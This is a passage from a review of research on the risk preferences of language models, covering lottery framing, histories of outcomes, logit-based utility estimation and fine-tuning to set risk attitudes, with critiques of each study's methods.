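Even a word like "likely" gives a model some information about the odds. Ge and colleagues often left the odds out entirely and showed the model a list of past payoffs, which is closer to the information an investor has. They also swapped the order of the options, turned gains into losses and asked for explanations, so one experiment tests several kinds of invariance.

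### Three pairs of lotteries

The whole study rests on three pairs of lotteries, each offered once as money to win and once as money to lose.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values | Higher expected value, gains | Higher expected value, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
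| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

To create the histories, a program drew 20 or 100 payoffs per option from the same odds, four times for each length. Each pair of options therefore has nine versions, one with stated odds and eight with histories. Three pairs in nine versions, with gains or losses, two orders and three styles of explanation, make 3 × 9 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 324 questions. Each model answered each question ten times.

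Seven of the 20 models are commercial models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since overtaken. Another seven are open models, and the remaining six are versions of the open Olmo 3 models saved partway through training. The 360 human participants, all in the United States, answered six questions each and earned an average of $24 an hour. Ge and colleagues compare every model with the pooled human answers and with a program that always picks the option with the higher expected value.

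### Scoring invariance

Let p(x) be the share of runs in which a model picks option A in version x of a question. The scores for repeatability, which Ge and colleagues call decisiveness, and for invariance to order are then:

decisiveness = average of max{p(x), 1 − p(x)}

order consistency = 1 − average of |p(A listed first) − p(A listed second)|

If a model picks an option 90% of the time when the option comes first and 40% when it comes second, the model scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on that question. Prompt consistency is calculated the same way, from the gap between the highest and lowest shares across the three styles of explanation, so shares of 95%, 80% and 70% give 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

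The formula for frame consistency is different:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gains) − (1 − p(losses))|

A model gets a high score here if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. This scoring is right for an expected-value maximiser, which takes the gamble when it wins 4,000 on average and refuses it when it loses 4,000 on average. But the scoring gives odd results for other choosers, as the second pair shows.

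| Chooser | Gambles when winning | Gambles when losing | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Takes the sure gain, gambles to avoid the sure loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

A chooser who dislikes risk for both gains and losses gets the worst possible score, even though that preference is consistent. The typical human pattern in prospect theory, which is to be cautious over likely gains and gamble over likely losses, gets a perfect score. Ge and colleagues were surprised that gain and loss framing affected people much less than it affected conversational models. The scoring formula probably explains some of this, because it rewards both the usual human reversal and a pool of answers that is split almost evenly.

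Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are also different outcomes, so this score doesn't measure strict invariance. A stricter test keeps the outcomes fixed and changes only the words. For example, "200 of 600 people are saved" and "400 of 600 people will die" describe the same result. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave four scenarios of this kind to models that had to answer directly. All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording. The drop was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking step turned off, 62 for GPT-4.1 and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. So conversational models are sensitive to framing, even if the frame consistency score is a poor way to show it.

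Every model's gap was smaller when the model could first read two cards with further details about the options. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap was only 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini's was 66, up from 60 without cards. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, which could make a model choose the safe option under either wording. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less sensitive to the wording.

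### Two groups of models

Ge and colleagues measure similarity by correlating the choice shares of two choosers across all versions of the questions. The commercial models fall into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which are trained to reason before they answer, correlate with the expected-value maximiser at 0.86 to 1. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) all correlate with it at below 0.5. Correlations within each group are above 0.8, while those between the groups are mostly 0.6 or lower. The order of the options strongly affects the conversational models but hardly affects the reasoning models.

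The split between reasoning and conversational models remained when the prompt changed slightly. In a test of eight models with three different opening phrases, the average correlation was 0.91 between two reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one. Mikaelson and colleagues also find that newer models tend to choose closer to expected value.

A high correlation doesn't mean that a model reliably picks the better option. A model that picked it only 60% of the time on every question would still correlate perfectly with the maximiser, because its choice shares would rise and fall with the maximiser's. Ge and colleagues therefore also compute the average squared gap between the shares, which mostly leads to the same conclusions. Labels such as "conversational" depend on a model's settings as well as on the model itself, since users can turn Gemini 2.5 Flash's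 thinking step on or off.

Neither group chooses much like people. The highest correlation between a commercial model and the human pool is 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models' correlations are lower. People's correlation with the maximiser is only 0.14. But Ge and colleagues chose lotteries that lead people to depart from expected value, so these figures don't describe how people choose in general. People and reasoning models would presumably agree more often on everyday gambles, where one option is often clearly better.

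### When the odds become a list

Replacing the stated odds with histories of outcomes made the choices of all seven commercial models less like the expected-value maximiser's and more like people's. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. The commercial conversational models changed more when the history had 20 outcomes than when it had 100. People's choices, by contrast, became more like the maximiser's. Since the reasoning models changed little, this is probably why they look more human with histories.

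Most of the open reasoning models were not this stable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, chose almost like a maximiser when given stated odds but much more erratically when given histories. In their slides, Ge and colleagues warn that a benchmark that uses only explicit probabilities may overstate how rational models are.

However, a history doesn't contain quite the same information as the odds behind it. In the third pair, B is better according to the odds, but A has the higher total in about 41% of possible 20-outcome histories and about 35% of 100-outcome histories. In the first pair, the options are nearly tied, and a 20-outcome history reverses their order almost half the time. When a history reverses the order, a model that correctly adds up the payoffs should choose differently from one that reads the odds. The comparison is fair only if the maximiser also uses the payoffs in the list,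 and GPT-5.1's near-perfect agreement with it suggests that it does.

In that case, much of the gap may come from arithmetic. A conversational model that answers with a single letter has to compare two lists of up to 100 numbers without writing out any working. If it fails, its choices will look less rational, even though its attitude to risk may not have changed.

Reading a list of outcomes is also different from experiencing them. In many human experiments, people draw outcomes one at a time, decide when to stop and may forget the early ones. Ge and colleagues deliberately left this process out, because letting the model choose what to sample would add a second source of differences.

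### Asking for an explanation

Most models chose more like the expected-value maximiser when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when it asked for a letter alone. Asking for a mathematical explanation often made their choices less like the maximiser's again. But asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for either kind of explanation made its choices less like the maximiser's. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models.

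Surprisingly, asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation made their choices less mathematical. Ge and colleagues suggest that these models, which aren't trained in mathematical reasoning, write more without calculating better. But the prompt asks for "A" or "B" and then an explanation. A model that follows this order chooses before it explains, so the explanation can't help it calculate. In that case, the experiment measures the effect of being asked for an explanation, and a prompt that asks for the calculation first might give quite different results. Ge and colleagues say they didn't separate these two cases. They also didn't ask people for every kind of explanation, so the human comparison is incomplete.

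### What training has to do with it

Some of the open models have both a conversational and a reasoning version, and comparing the two helps show where the two groups come from. Ge and colleagues compared three such pairs: Qwen2.5-7B with its mathematical version, and Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B with their "thinking" versions. In all three, the reasoning version was much closer to the expected-value maximiser. They conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

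The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 show how its choices changed during training. Its developers first train a model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. When the odds were stated, the thinking and conversational versions already differed after the first stage, and the later stages changed little. But when the models were given past outcomes instead, the 7-billion-parameter thinking model became far more decisive after the second stage, so later training may help a model use a long list of outcomes.

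Olmo's training complicates the conclusion. Its developers started the conversational 7-billion-parameter version from the thinking version's first-stage checkpoint, so it had been through reasoning training too, yet it still chose like a conversational model. Perhaps further training on ordinary chat undid the effect, or perhaps reasoning training matters mainly because it makes a model work through a problem before it answers. Comparing the pairs doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two versions differ both in training and in how much they write before choosing. An easy test would be to let the conversational version calculate before it chooses.

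### Loss aversion without a trade-off

Ge and colleagues also fitted a prospect-theory formula to the choices. Their softmax rule includes a sensitivity parameter, β, that Wang and colleagues left out. β multiplies the difference in value between the options, so choices are nearly random when β is near 0 and almost always favor the higher-valued option when β is high.

In a question with only losses, λ multiplies every value, so the predicted choice depends only on β × λ. For example, β = 10 and λ = 2 give the same predictions as β = 20 and λ = 1. No amount of data from such questions can separate β from λ, which statisticians call an identifiability problem.

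The questions with only gains don't contain λ, so researchers can use them to estimate β and then divide the product λβ by β to get λ. But the result compares how decisively the model chooses among losses with how decisively it chooses among gains, so it is a poor measure of loss aversion. Measuring loss aversion requires a choice in which the model weighs a loss against a gain, and none of the three pairs includes such a choice.

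The estimates show how poorly this can work. Each cell gives the value with stated odds first, then the value with histories of past outcomes. The researchers limited every parameter to between 0.01 and 1,000.

| Chooser | Payoff exponent | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.33, 1.04 | 1000, 1000 | 1000, 1000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79, 1.05 | 1000, 1.20 | 1000, 1000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.57, 1.05 | 1000, 128 |
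| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.92, 0.70 | 3.89, 0.90 | 89, 12 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.84, 0.80 | 0.43, 0.48 | 159, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95, 1.31 | 1.58, 0.91 | 20, 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.51, 1.12 | 0.01, 3.42 | 150, 18 |
| Human pool | 0.04, 1.03 | 66, 0.89 | 0.49, 9 |

GPT-5.1 nearly always picks the same option. Once β × λ is large, increasing it further therefore changes nothing, and λ can rise to its limit even though the model does not weigh losses a thousand times as heavily as gains. GPT-4.1's λ of 0.01 most likely means that its choices among losses followed no clear pattern.

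The exponents aren't much more reliable. Together with its weighting parameter of 1.16, GPT-5.1's exponent of 1.33 leads to the same choice as plain expected value in all three pairs, even though the exponent alone suggests a taste for risk. Two of the Olmo thinking models have the same two values, presumably because they made the same choices. The formula has four parameters, but the stated-odds questions give it only six different decision problems to fit, three with gains and three with losses.

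Ge and colleagues later replaced λ with separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses. The payoff exponent estimated for people given stated odds then rose from 0.04 to 0.87. With an exponent of 0.04, 5,000 is worth only about 1.4% more than 3,500, while with 0.87 it is worth about 36% more, which is not far from the 43% difference for a risk-neutral chooser.

This jump is odd, because for these questions the two versions are the same formula. The new parameter for gains is the old β, and the new parameter for losses is the old β × λ. The old solution for people, with 0.49 for gains and about 32 for losses, was still available, so a better theory of human choice can't explain the change. More likely, very different exponents fit the human answers about equally well, and the search for the best one settled on a different value. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent in the new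 version runs from 0.32 to 3.59, which covers both strong caution and a strong appetite for risk but excludes the earlier 0.04. Ge and colleagues advise readers to rely on broad comparisons rather than precise estimates.

The problem also arises in research on people. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, studied how people choose between money now and more money later. Parameters estimated for the same person from different sets of questions generally had low correlations. Ballard and colleagues also mention earlier research in which loss aversion was hard to estimate separately from the curvature for losses.

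Gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss avoid the worst of the problem. Marks and Vollberg found values of λ close to 1 with such gambles, but they caution that if the fit includes questions with only losses, λ also reflects how consistently a model chooses among losses.

### Learning from results

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between the same two options 100 times without telling them the odds. After each round, the researchers showed the models the payoffs from both options. They ran 40 simulated players for each model and format, and 110 people did the same tasks.

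In the "chat" format, the earlier rounds were part of an ongoing conversation. In the "list" format, every prompt also contained a summary of all earlier choices and payoffs. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each group chose option B.

| Task | Option A | Option B | Gemini, list | Gemini, chat | GPT, list | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 0 | 90% chance of +1, otherwise −10 | 74 | 85 | 90 | 82 | 71 |
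| 2 | always 0 | 90% chance of −1, otherwise +10 | 16 | 14 | 33 | 49 | 28 |
| 3 | 50% chance of 6 | 8 whenever A pays 6 | 96 | 67 | 77 | 59 | 91 |
| 4 | 50% chance of 6 | 9 whenever A pays 0 | 61 | 50 | 53 | 51 | 65 |

B is worse on average in task 1 and better in the other three. In the first two tasks, both people and models mostly chose the worse option, as if the rare −10 or +10 hardly mattered. Prospect theory predicts the opposite for stated odds, where people give small chances too much weight. On these averages, the models' choices look quite similar to people's.

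The order of the models' choices looks very different from that of people's. Horowitz and Plonsky compared both with a simple rule that always picks whichever option paid more in the last round. Averaged over the tasks, the models' choices matched this rule 78% to 91% of the time, and people's matched it 67% of the time. Following the rule would mean choosing B in about 90% of rounds in task 1, 10% in task 2 and 50% in task 4, which is close to many of the models' figures. GPT in the chat format fits another rule better, which repeats the last choice if it won something and otherwise switches. In task 2, where neither option usually wins anything, this second rule mostly alternates between the two, and GPT chose B 49% of the time.

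People seemed to discount a rare event most about three rounds after it happened, and then gradually acted as if it were due again. A surprise also made them more likely to switch, even when it was a reason to stay. When option B gave −10, people who had just chosen A moved to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% after an ordinary +1. None of the models did this. They reacted strongly in the next round, but one round later the event had almost no effect.

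The list format should have helped, because a model could have worked out each option's average from the summary. Only Gemini clearly benefited, in tasks 3 and 4. But both models were small even for their time, and they had to answer with one letter. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports a better result from a game in which players repeatedly draw from decks of cards that pay rewards and occasional penalties. The models found the good decks earlier than people did, although they responded more strongly than people did to how often a deck gave a penalty.

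Newer models seem much less likely to overreact to one result, at least when they are given a tally of past results. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 256 invented work tasks in October 2026. Each task had two tools. A log of several hundred runs showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The model then learned that the better tool had just failed, and chose a tool for the next run. When the models had an irrelevant note in memory, they picked the worse tool in 0.4% of cases.

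The rate rose to 11.6% when the note was a "lesson" that the same model had written after seeing that one failure. The lesson contained no new evidence, since the log and the failure were already in the prompt. It had a larger effect when the log had no information about whether failures were independent. In that case, avoiding a tool that has just failed can be reasonable, because the fault that caused the failure might still be there. The effect was smaller but still present when the log included an explicit statement that failures were independent one-off events.

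## Reading preferences from a model's internal scores

The studies so far infer a model's preferences from its answers, which can take hundreds of repetitions per question. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can skip the repetitions and read how strongly the model leans towards each answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster do this for seven open models and estimate the same quantities for five closed ones from repeated answers. They are interested in delegation because someone who lets a model choose investments can't specify every trade-off in advance, so the model's default attitude to risk affects the ones left unspecified.

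### From scores to choices

Before a model writes its next word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / (e^(u₁/τ) + e^(u₂/τ) + …)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature. Suppose "A" has a score of 2, "B" has a score of 1, and every other token has a negligible probability. At temperature 1, the probability of "A" is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by τ doubles the scores, and the probability rises to 88%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same probabilities.

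Economists have used this formula to model people's choices since the 1970s. In their random utility model, a person has a stable utility uᵢ for each option and picks the option with the highest uᵢ + τεᵢ, where εᵢ is a random shock. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve in which the chance of a shock below x is exp(−e^(−x)), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the softmax rule.

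1. Fix the shock of option i and write t = e^(−εᵢ). Under the Gumbel distribution, t is positive and has density e^(−t).
2. Option i beats another option j if εⱼ is below εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. The chance of that is exp(−t·e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)).
3. Because the shocks are independent, the chances for all the other options multiply. Together with the density of t they give exp(−Kt), where K is 1 plus the sum of e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over the other options.
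4. Integrating exp(−Kt) over all positive t gives 1/K, which is the softmax probability of option i.

In the example, K = 1 + e^(−1) = 1.37, and 1/K is again 73%.

Economists who study people have to infer utilities from choices and assume a distribution for the shocks. Researchers who study an open model can look up the scores, and the only randomness is the software's draw. This is a practical advantage, but the equivalence holds for any scores. A model also uses the softmax rule to complete "The capital of France is", and nobody would call its score for "Paris" a preference. Buchanan and Foster rightly treat it as an empirical question whether the scores for "A" and "B" behave like preferences.

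### Portfolios with a return and a risk

Their prompt describes two annual portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns spread around the average. It ends with the words "I choose Option", so the next token is the answer. Returns range from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which makes 170 portfolios. To summarise the choices, Buchanan and Foster give a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ the utility

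V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

The bracket equals the average squared return. A positive β means risk aversion, and a higher β means more of it, whereas a higher payoff exponent means less. Suppose one portfolio has an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 30%. The riskier portfolio returns 6 percentage points more on average, but its bracket is 1,044 instead of 261, a difference of 783. A chooser therefore picks the safer one if β is above 6/783, or about 0.0077.

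This quadratic formula is convenient, but it has the well-known flaw of assigning less value to very high returns than to moderately high ones. At a β of 0.0114, the highest estimate in the study, a return of 60% is worth less than one of 44%. β is best read as a rough summary of how a model trades average return against spread.

The score gap between "A" and "B" also reflects any liking for the letter A or for whichever option comes first. Buchanan and Foster assume that

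gap = κ × (V of A − V of B) + bias

where κ is how strongly the scores respond to utility. To remove the bias, they show each menu again with the portfolios swapped. Suppose the gap is 3 in the original order and 1 after the swap. The utility part changes sign when the portfolios trade places and the bias doesn't, so the utility part is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and the bias is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. This model would answer "A" both times. The swap can't separate the letter from the position, because A always comes first. But random tokens in place of the letters made no meaningful difference, which suggests that position matters more.

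For the open models, a regression on the corrected gaps from 680 menus then gives κ and β. The developers of the closed models mostly keep the scores private, so Buchanan and Foster presented each of 400 menus 20 times in both orders and looked for the values of κ and β that make the recorded answers most probable. In both cases β is a ratio of two slopes, so indecision alone doesn't make a model look cautious, whereas it could in the study of verbal odds.

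### Six diagnostics

Before estimating β, Buchanan and Foster check whether each model's choices are consistent with stable preferences. The next table gives an example menu for each check, with options written as expected return/standard deviation.

| Diagnostic | Example menu | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any A and B | All the probability is on "A" and "B" |
| Reflexivity | A and B are both 10% / 30% | "A" and "B" are equally probable |
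| Monotonicity | A is 12% / 20%, B is 8% / 30% | "A" is more probable, since it has a higher return and less risk |
| Transitivity | Three portfolios X, Y and Z, two at a time | A model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z |
| Continuity | B stays at 10% / 30% while A improves in steps from 6% / 40% to 14% / 20% | The preference switches from B to A along the way |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A is 6% / 15%, B is 12% / 30%, and then a C of 4% / 50% joins them | The odds of "A" against "B" stay the same |

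Each diagnostic measures one kind of failure, unlike Afriat's index for budget choices. All twelve models had perfect scores for monotonicity and continuity. Their other results and β are below.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
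| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
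| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

The transitivity scores are good evidence of coherence. If a model's preferences were random from menu to menu, it would pass about half of these tests, but most of the twelve models pass over 95%. Claude 4.5 Haiku fails one in seven. Its preferences are estimated from 25 sampled answers per pair, so some of those failures may be sampling noise between nearly equal portfolios. Monotonicity scores are also far above chance, although a model can pass by giving the better portfolio a probability of only 51%.

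The tests for completeness and continuity show less than their names suggest. Completeness in economics means being able to rank any two options, but here it means answering in the requested format. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's failure rate of one quarter is the probability it gives to other tokens. A model passes the continuity test if it leans towards B at some steps and towards A at others, even if it jumps abruptly from certainty about B to certainty about A.

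#### When position decides

Nine of the twelve models score below 0.1 for reflexivity, so they nearly always give the same letter when the two portfolios are identical. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, since neither portfolio is better than the other. In their main text, Buchanan and Foster say that the bias therefore has no economic consequence.

Their appendix contradicts this. For the open models, they counted how often a model gave the same letter in both orders and so chose different portfolios. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs with equal fitted utility. The 42% is mostly harmless for the same reason as before, but the 14% is a problem because these are the decisions a user would delegate.

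Reflexivity is also a poor guide to which models have this problem. Gemma 4 has the worst possible reflexivity score, yet position decided only 4% of its return-risk trade-offs, compared with 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best score. The size of the models' internal scores probably explains this. Gemma 4's κ is 1.48 and Llama's is 0.04, so Llama's probabilities stay near 50% for almost any menu, including one with two identical portfolios. A model that chose by coin flip would get a perfect reflexivity score, as it would on Ge and colleagues' score for invariance to order.

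The same weakness affects the test with an extra option. If adding C changes the odds of "A" against "B" from 3:1 to 1:1, the score is 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5. If the odds change from 22,000:1 to 1,100:1, the score is about 0.1, even though the model picks A almost every time in both menus. With a closed model, 50 sampled answers couldn't reveal that second change, so the scores of open and closed models aren't really comparable.

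Dividing the shift by κ puts the open models on a common scale. The averages allow only a rough conversion, but C shifts Gemma 4's comparison of A and B by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of expected return, and Llama 3.1 8B's by about 4.2 points. Gemma 4 has the lowest independence score of all twelve models but the smallest shift of the seven open ones on this scale, so the ranking of the models does not hold. The general finding does hold, because a shift of two points is large compared with returns of 2% to 18%.

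### How stable is the risk attitude?

Every model has a positive β, so all twelve are risk averse in this task. The fitted utility also gives a certainty equivalent for any portfolio, which is the sure return with the same utility. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, it ranges from 7.1% for Qwen 3 8B, the least risk averse model, to −1.3% for Ministral 3, the most risk averse. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the portfolio a user ends up with can depend on which lab's model they use.

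They also repeated the experiment on the open models with two other prompts. One is more compact, and the other says "select" instead of "choose" and "comparing two portfolios" instead of "two options". Finally, they asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table shows the resulting values of β as certainty equivalents for the same 10% / 30% portfolio.

| Model | Original prompt | Compact prompt | Neutral prompt | Reasoning first |
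|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 6.9% | 6.2% | 8.0% | |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 7.1% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.1% | |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | −1.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 2.2% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.9% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | |

Llama 3.1 8B is one of the most cautious models with the original prompt and almost risk neutral with the compact one. Ministral 3 is the most cautious by a wide margin in one column and unremarkable in the others. For these two models, the prompt's wording matters about as much as the choice of model. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B are much more stable, so a model's risk attitude is not only an effect of the prompt. But a user can't determine from a single β, measured with one prompt, whether a model's risk attitude is stable or depends heavily on wording.

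The choice of menus affects how well the formula fits more than it affects β. Buchanan and Foster picked menus that would give the most precise estimate of β, which favours pairs with large differences. On these menus, the formula explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' corrected score gaps. On randomly drawn menus, β hardly changes, but the formula explains only 48% to 71%. The bias is even less stable. Qwen 3 8B leans towards the first option on the selected menus and towards the second on random ones.

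The main limitation of the method is that a one-letter answer leaves no room for reasoning. Buchanan and Foster compare such answers to fast, intuitive thinking in people, and argue that they are the right thing to measure when a model answers directly. However, many current models reason before they answer, and an agent that manages investments would probably do so at length, so the one-letter scores may not describe how these models choose. In the four models tested, reasoning changed β by between a quarter and almost a half (see the last column of the table), making two models bolder and two more cautious. Reasoning also strengthened the effect of position, whereas order hardly mattered in the purpose-built reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested. The four models are small and wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to, so neither result is strong evidence about larger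 models trained to reason.

### Changing the attitude

Users who want a model to take more or less risk than it does by default can ask it to. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested such prompts on six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a 13-question survey from personal finance. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and various chances of more, up to a 5% chance of $100,000. With a neutral prompt, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6, which counts as average risk tolerance. It scored 42.2 when prompted to act as a bold investor and 14.7 as a cautious one, well inside the high and low ranges. The version without instruction training changed less, scoring 31.2 as the bold investor and 21.4 as the cautious one.

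A prompt can easily move a model in the right direction, but setting a particular level is harder. Wang, Li and Chen showed the models up to 40 choices between lotteries, made by an artificial chooser with a known utility function, as examples to follow. More examples didn't make the models better at predicting the chooser's next decision.

Training worked much better. The researchers used six artificial choosers, three of which have a payoff exponent. One has an exponent of 0.29, which they call slight risk aversion, although it is well below the human average of 0.67. Another is more cautious, with logarithmic utility, equivalent to an exponent of 0. The most risk-seeking has an exponent of 6 and would value a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 17.8 tokens. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the choosers' decisions matched 58% to 97% of new decisions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which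 raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, reached 85% to 98% and did better in 32 of 36 comparisons. The choosers are slightly random, so even their own utility functions predict only 94% to nearly 100% of their decisions.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned a precise degree of caution. Half of the lotteries that Wang, Li and Chen generated come in pairs with equal expected values, and a model could match a cautious chooser on most of those pairs by always taking the option with the smaller spread. Checking the degree of caution would require estimating the trained model's caution parameter and comparing it with the target.

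Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B and two targets for β. For every training menu, they calculated the score gap a chooser with the target β would have and penalised the model for deviating from it. They also penalised position bias, answers outside the menu and changes in the odds when a dominated option appeared. They then estimated β again on menus the model had not seen.

| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | Reflexivity | Independence |
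|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

Each target is more than three standard errors from its estimate, so both lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper reports that they lie within them. The difference changes the certainty equivalent of the 10% / 30% portfolio by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the training still came very close to its targets.

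The better reflexivity and independence scores come largely from the extra penalties. When Buchanan and Foster trained with an earlier objective that targeted only the score gaps, β was just as close to its target, but the independence scores were 0.355 and 0.587. A model can therefore acquire a chosen risk attitude and still change its odds when an irrelevant option appears. With the higher target, however, 5 of 120 chains of preferences became circular, compared with almost none under the earlier objective.

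Both targets correspond to bolder choices than the untrained model's β of 0.0091 with the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that this method can make a model more cautious than it was before training. Buchanan and Foster also don't report how the trained models respond to the compact or neutral prompt, which matters because this model's β depended on the wording more than any other model's did.

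#### Carry-over after training

Wang, Li and Chen also tested their trained models outside lotteries, with a questionnaire about risk-taking in finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The model trained on the boldest chooser became the most willing to take financial risks and rated risky situations as less dangerous. In the other four areas, the trained models differed much less. This might be welcome in a model that gives financial advice, because a willingness to recommend volatile shares shouldn't make its safety advice careless. But it also means that developers can't expect a model trained to be cautious with money to be cautious in medical advice.

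Results can fail to carry over even between different kinds of questions about money. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B descriptions of 400 invented people. When they asked directly about each person's attitude to risk, Llama called 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk averse. When Llama played the same people and divided $10 between shares and government bonds, it put an average of $6.33 into shares as the men and $5.11 as the women. When it chose between lotteries and sure amounts, the difference almost disappeared. Its payoff exponent for gains was 1.22 for both sexes, and its λ was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women.

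Liu and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on pairs of statements. For a person labelled as risk-seeking, the preferred statement might be that risky bets feel thrilling, and the rejected one that safer options are better. The labels came from the direct question, so the training data contained the models' own stereotypes about women and men. To test the trained models, they wrote new descriptions of people who were clearly bold or cautious about gains, losses or both.

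The estimates moved in the right direction, but mostly for losses. When Llama played people who were cautious about both gains and losses, its λ rose from 0.32 to 0.55, so losses still counted for only about half as much as gains. Its exponent for gains fell only from 1.220 to 1.212. If we ignore any distortion of probabilities, the trained model playing a careful accountant would therefore still value a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 11.3 tokens, more than the gamble's expected value of 10. OLMo's parameters changed even less. The abstract of the November 2025 version accordingly claims an improvement only in the parameters for losses.

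The three training methods were more precise when the training more closely resembled the test. Buchanan and Foster trained on the score gaps that they later measured, and came within 13% of one target and about 1% of the other. Wang, Li and Chen trained on choices between lotteries and got a good match on new lotteries. Liu and colleagues trained on statements about risk but tested with lotteries, and the choices barely changed. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their models and data, but it is a reason to be sceptical that a model will choose cautiously just because it has learned to describe itself as cautious.

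All three methods produce a model whose attitude is either fixed or depends on a description of the user. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single model to follow an adjustable risk level.

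## Choices when the probabilities are unknown

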